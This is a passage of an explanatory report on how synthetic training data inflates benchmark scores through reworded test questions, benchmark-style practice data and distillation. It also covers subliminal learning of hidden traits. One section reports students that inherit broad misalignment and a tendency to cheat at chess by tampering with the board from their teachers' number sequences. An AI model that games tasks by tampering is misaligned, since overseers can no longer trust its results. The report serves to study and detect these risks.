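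Even when given raw documents as seeds, GPT-4 may still reproduce benchmark questions it has memorised. The document makes this less likely when its subject is far from the benchmark's, since an agent writing about uric acid is unlikely to recite a HumanEval problem. An agent writing coding tasks or brain teasers has more opportunity. Mitra and colleagues describe removing overlap with the training set only for a summarisation test they built themselves. Without a search of the 22 million pairs for the public benchmarks, using "no benchmark data as seeds" doesn't rule out test questions in the output.

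The question types are a separate issue because the researchers chose them partly with the LSAT in mind, and AGIEval includes the LSAT. Of the 15 reading-comprehension types they publish, eight are standard categories of LSAT logical reasoning.

If Orca-3 had mainly learned the LSAT's format, it should have improved more on LSAT logical reasoning than on other reading exams. The table compares Orca-3 with Orca-2.5, which didn't train on the new pairs. The gaokao is China's university entrance exam. The last column, calculated for this report, is the share of Orca-2.5's errors that the improvement removed.

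| AGIEval reading test | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logical reasoning | 43.5 | 63.1 | 19.6 | 35% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 62.5 | 75.8 | 13.4 | 36% |
| SAT English | 77.2 | 87.4 | 10.2 | 45% |
| Gaokao English | 77.5 | 87.3 | 9.8 | 43% |

Orca-3 gained the most points over Orca-2.5 on LSAT logical reasoning, but Orca-2.5 also had the most room to improve there. Orca-3 eliminated no greater a share of errors on that test than on the other exams. So the LSAT-style question types don't seem to have given it a special advantage on the LSAT, and much of what it learned was probably useful for reading questions in general. But all four tests are multiple-choice exams, and AgentInstruct had a flow dedicated to multiple-choice questions, so training on that format could have helped on all of them.

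Angulo and colleagues propose a way to separate the two. Before scoring a model, the tester chooses changes to the questions that leave the skill being tested the same, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, then reports scores on both the original and changed questions. For LSAT reasoning, a tester could also remove the five answer options and ask the model to explain in its own words what is wrong with the argument. A student model that has learned to analyse arguments should still do fairly well, while one that has mostly learned how LSAT answers tend to look would do much worse.

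## How much test-like data raises scores

Command R Refresh gained 9 points on HumanEval when Cohere added evolved code to its training data, but we can't tell from this result how many of those points came from copied problems. Researchers measure the effect of test-like data directly by deliberately training one model on it and comparing that model with one trained without it.

Yang and colleagues ran an extreme version of this experiment in 2023. They had a language model reword every question in a benchmark, checked that n-gram overlap didn't detect the reworded copies, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. For HumanEval they used CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, and changed the names, style and procedure of the code.

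| Benchmark | Student | Before | After training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

A much smaller model trained on a disguised copy of HumanEval had therefore overtaken GPT-4, which scored 67.0 on the test at the time. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also worked, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's score to 80.9. The effect was much weaker when the copies differed more from the answers the test requires. CodeLlama scored only 48.2 on HumanEval after training on solutions in C instead of Python.

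The scores in the table are best read as an upper bound, because ordinary contamination raises scores much less. Yang and colleagues trained their student models on every question in the test and nothing else, and for MMLU they made 16 passes over the questions. By contrast, CodeAlpaca's few matches with HumanEval are scattered among thousands of other examples, and developers often make only two or three passes over their instruction data.

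Two later studies varied the amount of test data in training. In one, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained models on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of the MATH test. Scores rose with the number of copies and with the size of the model. Even a single copy lowered the loss below the minimum that the researchers' formula predicted for any length of training on clean data. The effect shrank when they continued training on fresh data, which Yang and colleagues' student models did not receive.

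*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measures the gap between a model's accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases of them. In versions of Llama 2 trained on a leaked test, the gap averaged 19 percentage points wider than in the clean model, though this varied widely between versions. At one of the lower doses of leaked test data, it was 6 points wider. Training only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions didn't widen the gap.

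### Test questions that a model can recite

Some recent models have evidently seen a large part of certain tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by giving each a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

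The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting an answer as wrong whenever the model had recited the question. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The new scores are lower limits, because a model might have solved some of the recited questions even without training on them. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2, but all 17.2 points came from the 19.9% of questions it hadn't recited, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. If the unrecited questions were new to the model, memorization added only a few points to its GSM8K score. But ERNIE may have trained on those too without being able to reproduce them word for word. Training on the rest of the test may also have improved its score on them, which split-half experiments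 can test.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Recitation reveals exact copies, but a generator is more likely to produce reworded ones. Finding those requires the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3 because its data is open. They took all the data used after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and turned the texts into vectors.

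For each test question, they retrieved up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text posed the same task or a more general one, and a stronger Gemini model checked the pairs Flash flagged. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. The Olmo team had cleaned the data with standard filters, but these filters catch very few semantic duplicates.

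Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds. They searched only a small part of the pretraining data, and the first judge missed 30% of the hand-labelled CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

But false alarms could inflate the CodeForces figure, because a problem counts as duplicated if just one of its candidates passes. If the judges had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each unrelated candidate, independently of the others, 63% of problems with no duplicate would still appear to have one among 100 candidates. On the hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, though the second judge should have removed many such errors. False alarms matter little for MBPP, where the single closest text was a duplicate for about 90% of problems. For CodeForces that share was only 28%, so the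 true figure could be well below 76%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data accidentally contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. It had risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage of training, where the search found no copies. Even exact copies of half the test apparently added less than 5 points, far less than in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

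### Training on half of a test

In a controlled experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen questions) and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the step-by-step reasoning for the training examples.

For one of the benchmarks, MuSR, the researchers used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. MuSR's creators generated each story from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. To make a semantic duplicate, the researchers could change the facts about the innocent suspect and have GPT-4 write a new story with the same solution.

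The table shows one type of semantic duplicate for each benchmark. The last column shows a control benchmark from a supposedly similar field. The control is TrueDetective, which uses detective stories, for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
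| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the student gained more than 20 points on both halves, whether it had trained on exact copies or on rewritten stories. It can't have memorized the answers to mysteries it had never seen, so it must have learned something that helps with this kind of mystery, perhaps to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the improvement extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

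Shallow generalization is harder to detect than memorization, because a student that gets better at every mystery of this type will also score higher on paraphrased mysteries. The audit in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tests for a gap between scores on original and paraphrased questions, so finding no gap for legitimate training questions doesn't mean that training on them left scores unchanged.

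The ZebraLogic results don't fit the pattern as well. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and a version that combined shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered scores by about 9 points on both halves. The researchers suspect these changes took the puzzles and their reasoning too far from the original format. Exact copies helped, but many of the supposedly unseen puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

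### Whether the improvement is really shallow

Two of the three controls are weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. If the stories are too hard for the model, its score could stay flat even if its reasoning improved. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so there is little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to affect scores on it.

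HumanEval is a much better control for MBPP because both consist of short Python problems. The improvement from training on semantic duplicates of MBPP extended to HumanEval, where the score rose by nearly 12 points, more than it rose on either half of MBPP. This may be because the duplicates included new solutions structured differently from the originals, which could have taught the student more about Python. Training on exact copies raised the score on the seen half of MBPP by 17 points but lowered the HumanEval score by 6.

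Command R Refresh gained more on HumanEval than on MBPP, but so did Spiesberger and colleagues' student model after training on duplicates of MBPP itself. An uneven gain is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than it seemed, although the evolved data does contain copied HumanEval problems.

It is also unclear whether the MuSR improvement required duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that were most similar to MuSR questions but weren't duplicates, and its MuSR score hardly changed. They conclude that the improvement came from duplication, not similarity. But the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no MuSR-like problems among them, so the test shows only that loosely related text doesn't help.

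Scores rose just as much on the unseen mysteries, even though the training data contained no duplicates of them, only other mysteries of the same type. Training on new mysteries that match no test question, with reasoning by Claude, might have raised scores as much. Some of the improvement probably also came from learning how a stronger model reasons, since the researchers got larger gains with a better teacher. A fairer comparison would use the same teacher and format for duplicates and for entirely new mysteries.

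If new mysteries worked equally well, much of the effect would not be contamination. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a broader set of practices in which developers use what they know about a test's tasks when training a model. They don't regard this as malpractice, unlike training on the test data. But it still distorts comparisons between models, because one may score higher just from more training on that kind of task.

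### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

In the split-half experiment, the student trained only on duplicates. To learn what happens when duplicates are a small part of the data, Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated their natural rate from MBPP. Among the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were real duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000 training texts for each problem.

They then took 10,000 ordinary instruction examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored after ten passes over this mixture than after ten passes over the original 10,000 examples.

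| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The Olmo result is less solid than the other two. After five passes, the clean and contaminated versions of Olmo did equally well on the unseen half. By the tenth, the clean version's score had dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final difference. The clean Qwen models improved during training, and the contaminated ones were already significantly ahead after five passes. So the effect appears in more than one model family, although ten passes is more than many developers make.

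The rate is realistic for MBPP but perhaps not for other tests. Beginner Python exercises are among the most common programming problems, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Each mystery had only four duplicates, but together these made up 5% of the training set. The experiment shows what could happen to a reasoning test if similar problems became as common in training data as beginner Python exercises. A developer who used a generator to write thousands of puzzles in a benchmark's style could easily reach that level.

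### Practice questions without the test

*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benchmaxxing" for training on synthetic data that closely resembles a benchmark but contains none of its test questions. The paper compares the effects of benchmaxxing with those of training on the test set itself, in models of several sizes.

A higher benchmark score alone wouldn't show whether the data had taught a real skill, so they also tested each model on a held-out set that requires the same ability. Their Inflation Score is the amount by which the extra data widens the gap between the two accuracies. Written as a difference, it is

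Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscript 1 marks the model trained with the extra data, and 0 the model trained without it. Suppose a model scores 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out set without the extra data, and 70% and 50% with it. The score is (70 − 50) − (40 − 38) = 18, because benchmark accuracy rose by 30 points and held-out accuracy rose by only 12.

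Because the formula subtracts the original gap, the held-out set doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the benchmark, but it does have to measure the same ability, or a real improvement could look like inflation. With HumanEval as the held-out set, the formula gives about 23 for exact copies and −3 for semantic duplicates on Spiesberger and colleagues' seen half of MBPP, so by this measure the semantic duplicates caused no inflation.

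Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-like synthetic data can inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. A developer can therefore remove every test question and every reworded version from the training data and still get a misleading score. This fits the MuSR results, in which training on exact copies of test questions helped no more than training on other mysteries.

The team also tested whether the benchmaxxed models had learned to reason about arithmetic problems in general or only about those with stories like GSM8K's. They rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. In an invented example, Janet's 16 duck eggs might become 16 valves from a production line. The factory keeps three for testing, installs four in its own machines and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer is still (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18.

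The benchmaxxed models scored substantially lower on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to the original stories. The valve problem would count as a semantic duplicate of the egg problem, but learning to solve the egg problem apparently didn't enable these models to solve the valve problem. Whether two problems are equivalent for a student model depends partly on which features of a problem it has learned to use.

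A drop on a rewritten test doesn't prove benchmaxxing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase, but also often succeed on a paraphrase after failing on the original. If both kinds of change were equally common, the average score would stay about the same. The relevant measure is therefore the net drop, and even that could mean that the rewritten questions are harder.

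The same problem affects tests of coding agents. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of a set of familiar software tasks but only 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code. Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks were harder, and there was no comparable model that had never trained toward the original tasks to check this against. Thankaraj and colleagues could make that comparison in their controlled experiments because they trained models both with and without the extra data.

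They also audited 46 open-weight models and found similar patterns. This suggests that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Most developers who release a model's weights don't release its training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a gap came from synthetic practice questions, leaked test questions or something else.

### When similarity to the test made no difference

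Qwen2.5 0.5B improved on GSM8K after training on its own unprompted text, which seems to contradict this. To test whether some of that text resembled GSM8K and caused the improvement, Alemohammad and colleagues first removed anything that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test question. They then measured how similar the rest was to GSM8K questions, using the same embedding model as Spiesberger and colleagues. They split it at a similarity of 0.35 and trained a separate copy of the student on each part.

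The two copies improved by nearly the same amount throughout training. If similarity to the test had caused the improvement, the copy trained on the more similar text should have improved more. This is good evidence that training on synthetic data can raise a benchmark score without help from test-like questions.

The more similar part probably contained few test-like questions, so the result doesn't show that such questions have no effect. Alemohammad and colleagues chose 0.35 as a cautious cut-off and note that clearly different texts often score that high. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search for coding problems, 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but almost none were at the low end of the range they examined. The closest texts to MuSR scored about 0.4 and included no duplicates. Text on both sides of a 0.35 split may therefore have been mostly unrelated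 to the test questions.

Alemohammad and colleagues also trained their student on free-running text, whereas the MuSR examples were complete questions with worked solutions from a stronger model. The student's learning rate was low too, which limits how much each training step changes the model.

The results are compatible if test-like data raises scores most when it closely matches the test's questions, includes worked solutions and makes up a noticeable share of the training set. Generated instruction data often meets the first two conditions, since the methods produce requests with responses and developers often choose seeds or question types with a benchmark in mind. Whether it meets the third depends on the dataset. The improvement carried over to other tests for MBPP but apparently not for GSM8K, so it is less certain how much carries over in general.

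## What a student inherits from its generator unseen

A student model can pick up a preference, a skill or a tendency to cheat from its generator even when no training example mentions it. A careful search of the training set can find a reworded test question but may miss these traits. How easily the student picks them up depends partly on whether it learns from the generator's text or from its output probabilities.

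### Text and probabilities

Suppose a generator is continuing a list of numbers. It gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, and then picks 7. A student trained on the text sees only the 7, as in Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and AgentInstruct. A developer who has access to the probabilities can train the student on all of them, with this loss at each position:

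−Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the generator gave to token v, q(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student trains on text alone, the sum reduces to the standard loss, −log q(7). Averaged over many samples, training on text moves the student in the same direction as training on the probabilities, but with much more noise.

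The teacher's probabilities can reveal what it has memorized. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network to memorize random points, each with one of three random labels. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. A student trained only on the labels got about 30% right, which is roughly chance, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50%, even though random labels have no pattern to learn. The second student had partly reconstructed the teacher, including labels the teacher had memorized for points outside the student's training data.

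In another experiment, the teacher had memorized 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic without learning the rule behind them. Students that saw the teacher's probabilities for enough of these sums got all the others right when the researchers softened the probabilities, which makes the differences between unlikely answers easier to learn from. When the researchers sharpened the probabilities until they were close to plain labels, the students learned nothing specific to the teacher.

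### Passing on a benchmark through medical questions

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, tried this with a real benchmark. They trained a teacher on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, until it had nearly memorized the answers. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for 20,000 questions from either medical exams (MedMCQA) or school reading tests (RACE). The student never saw a GPQA question until the test. Both models were two-layer versions of BERT, an early Google language model that is far too small to answer graduate-level science questions.

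| What the student trained on | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Medical questions with their correct answers | 25.8 |
| Medical questions with the teacher's probabilities | 73.9 |
| Reading tests with the teacher's probabilities | 69.2 |
| Medical questions, each option replaced with random characters | 56.6 |
| Medical questions, all options replaced with the same string | 50.0 |

The student did no better than guessing without the teacher's probabilities, but with them it came close to the 77.3% scored by OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available. The last two rows rule out overlap between the medical questions and the benchmark's science as the explanation, because a question whose options are all the same string teaches no medicine. The benchmark knowledge also persisted when each student taught the next, with the fifth still scoring 72.2%.

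The set-up is extreme, since the teacher had learned little besides the test. The effect was also much weaker in larger and more modern models. Llama 3.2 3B reached only 39.4% with a contaminated teacher of the same size. Still, a developer could accidentally contaminate a student by distilling from a teacher whose training data is unknown, and a search of the student's data would not reveal it.

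### Number sequences and a clean teacher

Most instruction data contains the teacher's text but not its probabilities, so it matters more whether text alone can pass on benchmark knowledge. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of teaching a student, each using 3,000 training examples. The teacher either continued number sequences or answered ordinary questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and the student learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities.

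Teachers trained on GPQA appeared to pass something on in all four cases, with GPQA Diamond scores rising by 1.9 to 4.8 points on average across four Qwen and Gemma students. But training on any model's output can change a score slightly, so the team also taught one student, Qwen3 0.6B, with a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The last column of the table converts the difference into a number of questions, based on the sizes of the two tests (198 and 1,172).

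| Benchmark | Training data | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Numbers, text | 28.3 | 29.8 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Numbers, probabilities | 28.3 | 29.3 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Dolly, text | 26.3 | 31.3 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Dolly, probabilities | 25.8 | 29.8 | 8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Numbers, text | 47.4 | 56.3 | 104 |
| ARC-Challenge | Numbers, probabilities | 52.0 | 55.5 | 41 |
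| ARC-Challenge | Dolly, text | 49.2 | 57.3 | 94 |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly, probabilities | 49.0 | 56.7 | 90 |

The GPQA result for number sequences is well within noise. The controlled gain of 1.52 points amounts to three questions, and a score near 28% on a test this short has a standard error of about 3 points. The ten-question gain with Dolly text could be chance too, though all four students trained on it improved over their starting scores. A teacher answering ordinary questions can also write down useful facts, which it can't do in a list of numbers. All of these GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

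The ARC gains are too large to be explained by the test's small size, but they aren't evidence of leaked answers. That teacher had trained only on ARC's training questions, so it could pass on skill at this kind of question but not the answers to the test. Only the Qwen students improved. Gemma 2B's score moved by less than a point in every case, although it was about 11 points below its teacher. Most of the results come from a single training run, so it's hard to tell how much they would vary between runs.

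In the same study, students of teachers that refused any request containing a hidden trigger learned to do the same when trained on the teachers' output probabilities (up to 85.5% refusals), but hardly at all when trained on their text.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The best-known evidence that text can carry a hidden trait comes from Cloud and colleagues, who named the effect subliminal learning in 2025. Their basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has four steps:

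1. A system message tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as owls, and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the remaining sequences, without the system message, and then answers questions about its favorite animal.

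*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, although a person reading the training data would find only numbers.

The animals are a harmless stand-in for more worrying traits. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that other training had made broadly misaligned, meaning that they behaved harmfully in many situations. Students trained on these teachers' number sequences became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. These results suggest that if a student shares a misaligned generator's base model, deleting the harmful examples wouldn't be enough to make the generator's data safe.

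Later work extends this to behaviour in longer tasks. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) pushed a teacher toward cheating in a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it, such as by overwriting the board. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly finds that a generator's disposition can persist in synthetic records of agents at work after its harmful actions are removed.

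### Why the base model matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation is that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move toward the teacher whatever the training examples are about. A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Let the student have weights w and the teacher w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is

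dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Even a prompt about numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher or sideways, but not away from it. If the two models started from different weights, d is no longer small and the approximation fails.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for this movement inside the models and found that the system message about an animal acts much like adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activations. That vector affects both the numbers the teacher writes and its opinion of owls. A student that learns the vector predicts the numbers better and also acquires the opinion. When the researchers reversed the student's shift in that direction, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. This account also explains some of the failures. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits,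 giraffes and frogs didn't make the original model prefer those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either.

The signal in the text can be fairly simple. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is expected when students see full probabilities and surprising only when they see sampled text. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi's team traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, and it vanished when training skipped those positions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that even the order of the numbers hardly mattered in some very small models. They trained students on random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's responses. These students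 still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference, though students from another model family acquired only 5% to 36%.

Tang and colleagues also showed that transfer can occur without a shared base, although it is much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and the median increase among those was 35 points. When the two models had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between two different architectures, but it was similarly weak.

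The risk is lower for Evol-Instruct and AgentInstruct because their teachers and students had different base models. Self-Instruct's generator and student shared a base, but the generator was the original GPT-3 and had no added trait to pass on. The risk is greater when a developer tunes a model, has it write data, and trains another copy of the same base on that data. A company that uses each version of its model to write data for the next could easily be in this position.

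A trait can last through several such steps. For *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of a Qwen model. Each was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers the previous generation had produced. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did. The researchers chose two of the three starting teachers because more of their output passed the filter, so an average teacher's trait might fade faster.

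Training on a judge's scores, as in Agentic Self-Instruct, doesn't fully avoid the problem. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can pass from judge to student through scores alone, but they didn't detect this when they built the judge on a different model from the student's. The judge and student in Agentic Self-Instruct were unrelated models, so hidden transfer was probably unlikely there.

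### Faithful paraphrases and ordinary answers

Few developers train on lists of numbers, so it matters whether the effect also occurs in normal prose. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as how microscopes work. They dropped any paraphrase that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

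Compared with a student that learned from a neutral teacher's paraphrases, the student's preference rose by 19.1 points for dolphins, 11.1 points for eagles, and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The small gain for owls could have been due to chance.

The effect was about as strong when the sentences attacked the animal. A dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased hostile claims, for example that dolphins are vicious bullies, and its student still liked dolphins 18.1 points more than the control student did. The researchers inspected the paraphrases that another judge had flagged and found that the teacher had softened the insults in only about 0.3% of the dolphin examples. They can't rule out subtler differences in meaning, and no people rated the paraphrases. The result is still a concern for methods that rewrite existing text, because a filter that compares the meaning of the old and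 new versions would pass almost all of this data.

Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data can also pass a skill from a teacher model to a student. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the researchers removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the text of about 11,000 of the remaining answers reached 59.8% on letter counting. In a similar run, a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%, so practice with Alpaca didn't cause the improvement.

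The original model could already count letters a little, which probably made the skill easier to pass on. In another test, the teacher learned an entirely new task, predicting the output of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text had an R² of 0.00, no better than always guessing the average. Training on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position raised this to 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher. A generator's text may therefore strengthen what a student can already partly do but pass on little that is new. That would fit the weak GPQA results, though two tasks are not much evidence for a general rule.

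### The LoRA objection

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a cheap way to train a model. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the trained version is

W + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is the width they share, and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 correction has only 64,000. The idea behind the objection is that so small a correction can't simply memorize which numbers the teacher favours, so the training finds a shortcut that also changes the model's preferences.

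Their results fit this. The preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both faded at lower and higher ranks. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system message. A student trained with Qwen's default system message named wolves 50.4% of the time when that message was present and 12.9% when it was missing, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

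Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replies that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer worked well at low ranks. High ranks and full training still failed with 10,000 examples but succeeded with far more, up to 1 million for full training. Repeating the data didn't make up for having fewer examples, since 40 passes over 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full training in a small model. The effect is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, although a developer who trains all the weights on a modest dataset is less likely to see it.

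The dependence on the system message is a better reason to doubt how much the effect matters in practice, but it also makes a trait harder to rule out. When Vo and colleagues removed the default message, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so a test of their answers with the wrong system message would have missed the trait. The students' internal activations were still shifted in the direction of the original teacher's on every prompt.

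### Getting the training data back out

A generator can also reveal its own instruction data more directly, by reproducing it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Developers usually introduce this marker during instruction tuning, so the model associates it with that data and tends to write a request followed by an answer. They generated 1 million samples and searched the 939,000 examples in the model's public instruction data for the closest match to each.

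Many of the samples were near-copies, but tests that compare characters missed most of them. In one sample, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem with the same numbers, working and answer, but different wrong answer choices. The two versions scored 0.70 on a character-based measure, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, and 0.986 on embedding similarity. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would undercount the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten. Some of the matches could be coincidence, as with common programming exercises.

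The recovered data was good enough to train on. The researchers tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the generated examples, after some filtering with Gemini 2.5, and compared it with the same model tuned on the original data.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction data | 61.2 | 73.8 | 20.8 | 66.2 |
| Data recovered from the model | 60.5 | 78.5 | 17.1 | 50.3 |

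The student did about as well on most of the benchmarks the researchers tried but much worse on IFEval, perhaps because the samples included few requests with strict format rules. Models also repeated questions from reinforcement learning, sometimes word for word, which surprised the researchers because this training doesn't directly teach a model to reproduce the questions.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation partly trains the student on the teacher's own training data. If a generator's instruction data included benchmark questions, or practice questions in a benchmark's style, its student may learn from versions of them too. The student's developer would see only the newly generated text and might have no way to check it against the original. The experiments cover only open models, where the user controls the markers around a conversation. Companies that sell access to closed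 models usually don't allow this control. A generator also has less room to reproduce its training data when it rewrites a given instruction or works from a document than when it starts from an empty turn, so ordinary synthetic datasets probably contain a smaller share of recovered data.

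## Finding and removing benchmark items

A search for benchmark questions can compare words, meanings or effects on the model, and what it can catch depends on which of these it compares. The GSM8K question about Janet's ducks is a convenient test case because Yang and colleagues reworded every sentence but kept the arithmetic.

### Comparing words

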